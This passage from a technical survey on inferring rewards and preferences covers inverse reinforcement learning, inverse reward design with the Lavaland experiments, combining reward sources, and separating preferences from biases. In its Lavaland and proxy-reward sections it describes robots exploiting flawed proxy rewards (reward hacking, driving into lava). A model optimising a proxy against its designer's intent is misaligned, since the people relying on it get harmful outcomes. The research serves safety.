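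They needed only one reward that worked. They started with predicted travel times plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, and adjusted from there. They then measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a traveller had taken, on trips held out from training. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 43% with the hand-tuned penalties to 50%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which had data only in some regions, it rose from 45% to 56%. In relative terms, these are the improvements of 16% and 24% that Rawat and Rust cite.

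Some of the learned rewards are not preferences. The map wrongly listed a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes. The model compensated by learning a large positive reward for that segment. This produces good routes as long as the error stays in the map. If someone corrected the map but kept the reward, the model could score the road too highly.

Training and test trips came from the same two weeks on the same roads, so predicting the test trips did not require a reward that would work on a different road network. Models trained on one region did worse in others. The study interprets this as evidence of local preferences, but a reward identified only for one region's roads could also transfer badly. The match rate measures how well the model predicts the routes travellers took, so it can't show whether those routes served them best.

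### Assumptions that narrow the class

For questions that the ambiguity does affect, economists usually assume that they know the reward of one reference action in every state. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the reference action was replacement, at the known cost of a new engine. If the reference action has reward 0 and β = 1, the model's equations reduce to

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − ln P(reference action in s)

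where s′ is the state that follows the reference action. Only V is unknown, so the analyst can solve for it. The log-odds then give every Q, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] from each Q gives the reward.

In the app, an analyst might assume that a click on "short" is worth 0 in both states. People click "short" 29% of the time, and −ln 0.29 is about 1.24, so V is 1.24/(1 − 0.9), or 12.4, in both states. A click on "long" must then be worth 0.9. These values are the clicking reward, which fits the observed choices perfectly but is wrong if the person cares about reading.

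Kang calls setting the reference action's reward to 0 a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because forecasts can fail if the assumed reward is wrong. The app example supports Rawat and Rust. In a one-off choice, setting one option's utility to 0 only fixes the zero point. In a sequence, setting one action's reward to 0 in every state also fixes how good the states are relative to each other, which is a claim about the person's preferences. That claim is easier to defend when the reference action ends the process, as in a model Rawat and Rust describe of people reading serial fiction, where quitting is worth 0 and leads to no further choices.

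The calculation also assumes that the discount factor, γ, is known. If people care only about reading, the log-odds of clicking "long" equal γ times the value of a long reply. Log-odds of 0.9 could therefore come from a patient person with a mild taste for long replies (γ = 0.9, value 1) or an impatient person with a strong one (γ = 0.45, value 2). Economists often assume a value for γ, though Rawat and Rust report that choices can identify it under certain restrictions on the reward.

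Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the ambiguity. If the analyst assumes that reward depends only on the reply being read, the reading reward is the only candidate, up to a constant, because any h that differed between the two states would make the reward depend on the click. The method that let the simulated ant learn to crawl with two disabled legs makes this kind of assumption. Kang shows that its guarantee needs four conditions: the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact optimum. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. For rewards that change over time, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the class by assuming that they change rarely or are built from a few shared features.

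Asking people to compare short stretches of experience can reveal more about their preferences than watching them act. Suppose the operator asks whether the person would prefer a turn in which they read a long reply and click "short", or one in which they read a short reply and click "long". At β = 1, someone with the reading reward picks the long reply 73% of the time, and someone with the clicking reward picks it 29% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that if β is known, enough such comparisons identify the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof assumes that people judge each stretch only by what happens within it and ignore where it leads.

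### Watching the same person in different environments

The assistant could also have learned what the person wants from the swapped buttons that misled it. Someone who values reading would switch to clicking "short" 71% of the time, while someone who values clicking would keep clicking as before, so the assistant could usually tell them apart after a few dozen clicks. This assumes that the person has noticed the swap, because someone who values reading but doesn't know about the swap would also keep clicking as before.

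Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the transitions or the person's discount factor differ between them in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one function in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward in both, and that reward differs from the original by more than a constant. A second environment also makes the model testable, because there may be no reward that fits the person's behaviour in both.

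If the environments are too alike, the result holds in theory but has little practical use. Suppose that in the second version of the app the buttons work normally, except that one click in ten has no effect on the length. The reading reward predicts that the person clicks "long" 70.9% of the time, and the clicking reward predicts 71.1%. An analyst would need roughly 200,000 clicks for that gap to reach two standard errors.

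The choice of environments therefore matters a great deal when demonstrations are hard to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing them. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods needed.

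Their guarantee assumes that β is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the assumed β is wrong, an extra error remains, proportional to how far the person's behaviour is from optimal under the assumed model. The method also requires every demonstration to come from the same reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the case where different experts, each in a different environment, share one reward. A shared reward is plausible for drivers who all want to get home quickly, but much less so for people who prefer replies of different lengths.

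## How does inverse reward design infer what a designer wanted?

People often tell a system what they want by writing its reward function. An engineer might give a robot 1 point for reaching a target and subtract 0.2 for each patch of grass it crosses. This written function is the *proxy reward*, and the objective the engineer has in mind is the *true reward*, θ here. The two can differ because nobody can anticipate every situation a robot might meet. If the engineer pictured only grass and dirt, the proxy contains no sensible penalty for lava, and a robot that optimizes the proxy may drive into it.

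In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should treat the proxy reward the designer wrote as evidence about θ instead of as its definition. Inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar inference from a person's behavior.

### A reward function as a choice

In the causal graph for this method, θ and the *training environment* (the maps on which the designer tries out the reward) both have arrows to the proxy. The graph has the same structure as that of a single turn, but the designer chooses a reward function instead of a reply, and the menu consists of the rewards they could have written and the environment in which they judge them.

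The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. To make this exact, let the reward be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses, so that θ is a list of weights. Write φ(w) for the average feature counts of a robot that optimises proxy w in the training environment M. The true value of that robot's behaviour is then θ·φ(w), each count times its true weight, added up. The choice rule is softmax, applied to whole reward functions:

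P(w given θ and M) = exp(β θ·φ(w)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = Σ exp(β θ·φ(v)), where the sum runs over every proxy v the designer could have written.

Bayes' rule turns the choice rule around to give the posterior, the robot's belief about θ after seeing the proxy:

P(θ given w and M) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ·φ(w)) / Z(θ)

The weights the designer wrote appear in this formula only through the behaviour they produce in training. Two proxies that produce the same training behaviour therefore provide the same evidence about θ, even if their weights differ.

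Suppose the designer chooses between two proxies. One leads the robot along a route with no grass, and the other leads it across five cells of grass. The routes are otherwise equally good. The true weight of grass is either −0.2 or 0, equally likely beforehand, and β = 2. If the weight is −0.2, the grassy route earns 1 less reward, so the designer picks the grass-avoiding proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the weight is 0, they pick it half the time. Seeing the grass-avoiding proxy therefore raises the probability that the designer minds grass from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

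The same proxy provides no direct evidence about lava. The training map has no lava, so every proxy produces a path with zero lava cells, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. The robot's belief about lava stays at its prior, unless the prior links the lava weight to the grass weight.

### The constant that doesn't cancel

Z(θ) has to stay in the calculation because it varies with θ, unlike the normalising constants that Bayesian calculations can often ignore. In the grass example, the chosen route has no grass, so exp(β θ·φ(w)) equals 1 whether or not the designer minds grass. Z is about 1.14 if they mind it and 2 if they don't. Since only Z differs between the two hypotheses, the belief would stay at 0.5 without it.

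For a realistic robot, Z is very hard to compute. The designer could have written infinitely many proxies, and each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem to work out how a robot with that proxy would behave. Statisticians call such a likelihood "doubly intractable".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, works out the behaviour each one produces, and sums over those. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the routes the robot could take, and raises that sum to the power β. This is equivalent to running inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated the proxy's behaviour β times. In the grass example, the robot updates as if it had seen two trips along the grass-free route. Each trip has probability 0.73 if the designer minds grass and 0.5 if not, so the posterior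 is 0.73²/(0.73² + 0.5²), or about 0.68 instead of 0.64.

The second approximation shows that a proxy is only about as informative as a few demonstrations in the training environment, so it leaves much of the same uncertainty about what the designer wanted.

### Acting on an uncertain reward

A robot that maximises expected reward can still enter the lava when it knows that the lava weight is uncertain. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and crossing one lava cell saves five steps, each with a reward of −0.1. The average weight is 0, so crossing raises the expected reward by 0.5 and the robot crosses. Maximising expected reward is the same as maximising the average reward function, and averaging discards the uncertainty that the inference preserved.

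Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. Their robot samples possible values of θ from the posterior and chooses the plan that does best in the worst case. Crossing the lava could score as low as −9.5 relative to the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

This caution also makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar cell that holds a pot of gold, because the cell looks just as uncertain as lava. The robot would do better if it could ask about the cell first. In the example, with rewards measured relative to the detour, always taking the detour earns 0 and always crossing earns 0.5 on average. A robot that could ask would cross only when the weight was 0 or 10, and would earn 3.67 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior well.

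Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point of the reward, which choices don't reveal. Adding a constant to the features doesn't change which plan has the highest expected reward, but it can change which plan has the best worst case. If one of two actions has all its features set to zero, the robot picks that action unless the other is better under every sampled θ. The researchers compared three reference points, and the average feature counts from training worked best. With that reference point, the robot falls back on behaviour like what the designer saw, which is sensible when the new map is mostly like the old one.

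### Lavaland

The main test took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot heads for a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often a robot entered lava, and compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation and planned for the worst case. There were four conditions:

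| Condition | What the robot senses | How lava can mislead a literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training gave the designer no reason to set the lava weight correctly |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with three terrain indicators | The sensors agree in training, but in the test one reads lava as grass and the other as target |
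| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, distributed differently for each terrain | A formula fitted to dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary score |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to label lava as one of the three |

In the first three conditions, the robots that inferred θ entered lava less often than the robot that took the reward literally. The third result is the most impressive because lava was unknown to both the designer and the robot. Many weightings of the 50 numbers fit the behaviour on familiar terrain but imply very different rewards for lava, so a worst-case planner avoids it.

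Every robot did worse with classifier features. When a map has several lava cells, the classifier is fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target, which is the worst possible mistake for a literal robot. The inferring robots did worse because the reward depends on the classifier's output instead of directly on the raw observations. The inference has to find rewards that match the training behaviour and also recover the uncertainty hidden by the classifier, which is harder than when the reward is a weighted sum of the observations.

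No human designer took part. In the first two conditions the researchers drew the proxy at random, and in the other two they fixed it at 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Lavaland is good evidence that the robot can avoid terrain its instructions don't cover, but it doesn't show that people write rewards the way the formula assumes.

### Which environment the designer had in mind

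The posterior can be misleading if the robot is wrong about M. Suppose the training simulator contained some lava, but the engineer never looked at the maps where the robot met it. One proxy takes the robot across a single lava cell and another avoids it. The true lava weight is −1 or 0 with equal probability, and β = 2. The engineer picks the first proxy, unaware of the lava. If the robot assumes the engineer knew about the lava, it treats this choice as evidence that they don't mind it, and lowers its probability that lava is bad from 0.5 to 0.19.

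The opposite mistake is safer but still makes the robot less useful. The engineer may have tested the robot on lava, seen that the lava did no harm and set its weight to 0 on purpose. If the robot's inference doesn't account for those tests, the robot will keep avoiding lava unnecessarily.

Instructions in ordinary language make M harder to identify. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt to an AI agent as a proxy for the user's intent. The prompt leaves out requirements the user took for granted and alternatives they had already rejected. To apply inverse reward design, the agent would need to know which cases the user had in mind while typing, and there is usually no record of those. The person may not have chosen the written reward, either. *RDA* (2026) describes a set-up in which a system writes the reward function from a designer's instruction. The instruction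 is then the evidence about θ, and inferring θ from it requires a separate choice rule.

Even when the robot knows M exactly, the method assumes that θ didn't influence which environment the designer used. In full, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ given w and M) ∝ P(θ) P(M given θ) P(w given θ and M)

Inverse reward design leaves out the middle term, which is harmless only if that term is the same for every θ, and it may not be. Suppose designers who mind lava remember to put some in their test maps 60% of the time, while designers who don't mind it do so 10% of the time. A map without lava then lowers the probability that the designer minds it from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.31. But a designer who hates lava might have chosen a site that has none, in which case its absence would raise that probability instead. We can't tell from the maps alone which explanation is right, and the standard formula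 leaves the probability at 0.5 in both cases. A hidden factor that affected both the designer's goals and their choice of maps would cause a similar problem.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent will act. The designer therefore has to provide for outcomes that may turn out to be impossible. Under this and other assumptions, including that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another, the paper proves a lower bound on the information a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The bound is proportional to 1/p, where p is the highest chance that any given outcome is attainable. If p is one in a million, the designer in effect has to list about a million safe outcomes to be fairly sure that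 the agent can reach one of them.

A designer who knew the environment could skip most of the list, so testing a reward helps a lot when the test map is similar to the one where the robot will work. Testing helps much less when the robot goes somewhere new, which is the case inverse reward design is meant for.

### Errors and rewards the model can't represent

The observation model allows designers to make mistakes, but it assumes that the probability of a mistake depends only on how much true reward it loses in training. Real designers may make systematic errors, such as setting every penalty too low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such errors among their model's omissions.

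The true reward must also be among the rewards the robot considers. Suppose the robot describes each cell by the red, green and blue values of its colour, and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the three. Lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. The value of the target must then equal the value of lava plus the value of grass. No reward of this form can penalise lava and grass while rewarding the target, so the robot cannot infer the true reward however much evidence it has.

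According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), weighted sums of features are still a common simplification because they make reward inference tractable and easy to explain. In one simulation in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), however, the true reward included interactions between features, while the inference assumed a plain weighted sum. The system became nearly certain about the reward but still performed badly in new environments. A robot with such misplaced certainty would not recognize that it should be cautious or ask for help.

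### One proxy for each environment

Designers often find that a change that fixes the robot's behaviour on one map spoils it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and then combine them:

P(θ given all proxies) ∝ P(θ) × P(w₁ given θ and M₁) × … × P(wₙ given θ and Mₙ)

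Multiplying this way assumes the proxies are conditionally independent given θ and the maps, just as a person's picks between replies are assumed to be independent given θ and the menus. In the graph, no proxy has an arrow to another, and θ is the only unrecorded cause they share.

If the designer considers two maps like the one in the grass example separately and writes a grass-avoiding reward for each, the probability that they mind grass rises from 0.64 to 0.76. If they copy the first reward to the second map, the copy adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.64, but the formula still gives 0.76. A designer who sets penalties too low on every map causes a worse problem, because each new proxy reward can make the robot more confident of the same wrong answer.

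Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Participants used sliders to set the reward weights, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Working on one at a time took 51.4% less time on average. The resulting rewards also had 69.8% less *regret* in new environments. Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Some of that improvement could have come from treating the rewards as evidence, so the researchers also treated the jointly designed rewards as evidence and found that separate design still led to lower regret.

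The benefit was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five on every map, each map was as hard as the whole problem, and with only two, the task was easy with either method. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

The researchers showed participants a route generated from a hidden reward and asked them to reproduce it. The hidden reward let the researchers measure regret, but it also guaranteed that the same θ applied to every map. Someone designing for their own purposes may want slightly different things in different places. Participants could also have carried slider settings from one map to the next, so the method's success suggests that it can tolerate some dependence between proxies, but doesn't show how much.

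### When the evidence conflicts

Multiplying probabilities works badly when a wrong model of at least one source makes two sources contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say so to impress her friends, or she may really want toast but give in to temptation.

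Suppose a robot treats a person's words and habits as two independent measurements of her preference θ, each with a normally distributed error of variance 1. Combining them centres the robot's belief halfway between the two and cuts the variance to 0.5. The variance would be the same if the two measurements agreed perfectly, so the conflict between them doesn't make the robot less sure.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues simulate a robot that sometimes follows one of two rewards and sometimes the other, then infer which single rewards would explain its mixed behavior. They prove that following any of the inferred rewards scores at least as well on the true reward as following the worse of the original two.

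Guarding against more possible errors in the rewards leaves the robot with less guidance. In a simulated kitchen, one reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Cake and toast need dough, and making it uses up the flour needed for pasta. If at least one of the rewards is right, the best dish is cake or toast, so the robot should make dough and then wait. If both 3s could be mistakes, pasta might be best, so the robot should leave the flour alone. One version of the method makes the dough and another saves the flour. Which version is better depends on the errors one expects, and can't be determined from the two rewards alone.

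### Choosing the next question

Mindermann and colleagues describe a woman who designs a reward for a flight-booking assistant. The assistant picks the right flight in training, so she stops without noticing that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer only that the chosen flight was the best available.

In active inverse reward design, the system asks the designer to choose between rewards. With one, the agent would book an overnight flight for 6 dollars, and with the other, a daytime flight for 8. Neither is the best flight on offer, but her answer shows how she weighs sleep against money. In causal terms, the system intervenes on the set of rewards she chooses from, selecting each set to be as informative as possible given her previous answers.

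Small menus can reveal more than large ones. If a designer who never errs picks the best of ten rewards, there are only ten possible answers. If the designer compares the rewards two at a time, the answers can reveal the full ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible rankings. In Mindermann and colleagues' simulations, a large menu gave better results on the first question, but small menus overtook full inverse reward design after about five questions, even when the system picked the menus at random. Choosing informative menus helped further. The simulated designers followed the same choice rule, with the same β, that the inference assumed. Real people might find some of these comparisons confusing.

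Asking about more rewards can't reveal the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava, so the system has to change the map. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes the new environment that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about θ the most. The designer then revises the reward, and the process repeats. Changing the environment this way is an intervention on M. The robot bases its proposals on proxies it has already seen, so a designer's indifference can't explain what a proposed map contains. Indifference may still explain what is in the maps that the designer chose at the start.

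He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, it reduced regret faster than proposing random scenes or the most crowded ones. In a second study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution designed rewards for the way they wanted the car to drive. Rewards designed with the robot's proposals led to the fewest violations of seven checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. On one nearly empty road with two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. In other scenes the car passed every check but narrowly missed another vehicle, which the experts disliked.

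One of the method's two update rules requires the designer to provide a single reward that works on every map so far. It treats each revision as independent evidence about all of those maps, which is a doubtful assumption. Suppose the designer has written the grass-avoiding reward, and the robot then proposes a map with no grass. The designer sees nothing to fix and keeps the reward. This choice gives no new evidence about grass, but the update counts the first map again and raises the probability that the designer minds grass from 0.64 to 0.76. The other rule avoids this double counting because the designer provides a reward for the new map alone.

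The robot can also propose only scenes that its simulator can generate. If the simulator's builders never thought of lava, the designer won't see it in a proposed scene before the robot encounters lava.

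## Can preferences be told apart from false beliefs and biases?

Suppose a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses it. Most people would say that the student wanted to meet the deadline and underestimated the work, but the same behaviour fits a student who wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this example to show that a softmax choice rule, which treats errors as random, leaves out people's tendency to misjudge how long things take in a consistent direction.

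An observer who doesn't know the choice rule must use behaviour alone to infer both what the person wants and how they get from wanting to acting. Even unlimited data isn't enough to do this without further assumptions. Some assumptions make the inference possible, but its accuracy then depends heavily on whether they are right.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person thinks, including their biases and false beliefs. The softmax rule with a given β is one planner. To make the observer's task easier, they assume that it already knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, so it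 can predict every action. The observer then only has to split π into a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π.

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour π, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Take the person who asks a clarifying question now to get a better answer on the next turn. At least four pairs fit their behaviour exactly:

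| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead to get as much reward as possible | Positive for the better answer |
| Plans ahead to get as little reward as possible | Negative for the better answer, by the same amount |
| Follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else |

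An assistant that accepted the second pair would try to keep good answers away from this person. Under the third it would have no reason to do anything, and under the fourth it would try to make the person keep behaving exactly as before. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that no cautious compromise is safe, because whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

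Watching the person in a second environment often removes the shaping ambiguity in sequential choices, but it doesn't necessarily separate preferences from false beliefs and biases. A planner whose output doesn't depend on the reward can produce any behaviour in the new environment too.

False beliefs make preferences hard to infer, just as odd planners do. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a full house at poker, and only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but with different beliefs they lead to the same call. Reading the procedure in Alice's head might show which explanation is right, but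 only to someone who already knew which part of it stood for her chance of winning.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

Choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not rule out the pairs in the last two rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour gives π, so the pair's shortest program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The pairs in the last two rows need only a program for π plus a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

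A person's behaviour can be explained equally well as minimising the opposite reward. If (p, R) is the correct pair of planner and reward, we can define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward it receives and then does what p would do. The pair (−p, −R) flips the sign twice, so it produces the same behaviour. Its program is at most slightly longer than the program for (p, R), so simplicity hardly distinguishes what someone wants from its exact opposite.

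Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complicated than the simplest ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In experiments, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is the weakest part of their case. A complicated pair could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, particularly if brains contain something like a planner and a reward. The reasoning may also be too broad, because one could argue in the same way that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe. But even if the correct pair is the simplest, its opposite is only a few symbols longer, and an assistant that acted on the opposite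 would do about as much harm as it could.

### How far a few assumptions go

The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. These are claims about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and observed behaviour can't establish them. One such assumption is that people are at least somewhat good at getting what they want, which is enough to rule out the possibility that a person is minimising their reward. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

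It is an open question how many labelled examples of preferences and biases a machine would need to tell them apart. In the optimistic scenario in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), a few would be enough to give the system a rough model of what a preference is, and it could then learn the rest from novels and psychology papers. In the pessimistic scenario, the two categories are too intermixed for a few examples to be enough. Anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, has nearly the same form as a taste, while hindsight bias looks nothing like either, so labels for one bias may not help with another. The psychology papers wouldn't help in this scenario, because the system would treat their sentences as more human behaviour to predict, not as information about which behaviour is a mistake.

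Shah and colleagues tested how well preferences can be inferred in practice under modest assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. Assuming consistent planning isn't enough alone, because someone who minimised their reward in every task would also be consistent. It is also a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

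The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrators' planning, so that it predicted behaviour from a map and a reward. They then searched for the reward that would make the network's predictions match the demonstrator's behaviour on a new map.

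Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from that inaccuracy far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Even when the rewards for some tasks were known, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. A better network might have given a different result, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether the assumptions suffice in principle. It does show that an assumption strong enough to avoid the impossibility proof may still be of little practical use.

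### Inferring beliefs, biases and preferences together

Another approach is to write down the biases one thinks people have and infer them along with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people choosing where to eat. In its model, each possible person has utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a level of softmax noise, and possibly a bias towards the present. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over all of these.

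The bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change of mind, so they set off for a vegetarian cafe, pass a donut shop on the way and go in. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

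In one test, someone ate at the donut shop twice and once took the long route to the cafe. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that they prefer donuts and treats the third trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues does account for it, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because a detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the cafe, but with a margin of error of 7 points, this may not be a real majority.

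The long route has other explanations. If it passes a noodle shop that is closed, the diner may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked for explanations of the single trips, without saying what the diner knew, people's answers often involved such false beliefs. The model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched those of the human judges.

Joint inference avoids the impossibility result because the list of possible planners is short and every planner on it at least aims at what the person wants. The list and its prior probabilities are the normative assumptions. The 0.59 depends on them, and it rises if high noise is given a lower prior probability. The study shows that a program given these assumptions can make everyday inferences about temptation and ignorance. It can't show that the assumptions are true, because its measure of success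 was agreement with human judges, who presumably share them.

### When a bias helps the observer

A bias that the observer understands can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfect rationality would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with many biases, each of which changes one part of the calculation an optimal planner would make. Some simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, for example, and others cared only about the near future. In small random environments, every kind of bias they tried except a distorted sense of gains and losses improved the inference at some strength, provided the observer knew the bias exactly.

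Behaviour is informative about a person's reward only to the extent that it changes with the reward. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer tried to work out which of four rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing under all four, so the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged normally under some rewards but went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. From their behaviour, the observer gave the true reward a probability of about 50%. Softmax noise can help the observer for the same reason, as it does in one-off choices.

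An observer still has to account for biases. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as softmax choosers, its beliefs sometimes ended up worse than the ones it started with. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a larger one further off. The observer assumed they had seen both and concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much more valuable.

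The observer's model of the bias often didn't have to be exact. Knowing that a person was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, or even modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness, usually gave much better results than assuming softmax. But the observer needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a fully rational one. All the people in these experiments were simulated, so the observer could know their biases better than anyone knows a real person's. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of asking people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would at least make the bias known.

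How much a slightly wrong model matters depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the worst kinds of small departure from the assumed behaviour can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. For example, suppose an observer assumes softmax choice with β = 1 and doesn't allow for slips, but the person's finger slips once in a thousand choices. If the person otherwise almost always picks the long reply, they will pick it about 99.9% of the time. The observer will infer a utility difference of about 6.9, whether the real difference is 10 or 1,000. Under further assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models then produce better inferences.

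### People who are still finding out what they like

Some mistakes disappear as people gain experience. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone. The person sees how rewarding each choice was, but the observer doesn't.

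Their first model of the person is a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can find out which option is best by assuming it is the person's most recent choice. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an assistant that always copied the person's previous choice would lose at most 1 more in total than the person did.

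As with noiseless choices between replies, the observer can't in general find out how much better the best option is. A no-regret learner might choose thrillers every time if thrillers were worth 1 and every other genre 0, but it might also do so if all genres were equally good.

In the second model, a person's estimates of each option's value improve over time, but their choices keep their softmax noise. As with any softmax chooser, an observer can use that noise to infer how much the options differ in value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can treat the overall choice frequencies as if they came from a fixed softmax chooser, because early mistakes affect the estimate less as choices accumulate. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies and β = 1, and the person picks at random for the first 100 films and then chooses thrillers 73% of the time. The observer's estimate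 of the difference is about 0.88 after 1,000 films and about 0.99 after 10,000.

The observer must still know β and fix the zero point. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely picks some option, because the observer then has little evidence about that option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that some method can match the person's softmax choice probabilities with an average error that shrinks at a certain rate. They also note that their second model requires the person's estimates to eventually become perfect. If someone's view of their own experience stays distorted, the early mistakes would persist.

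### A bias that looks like a different world

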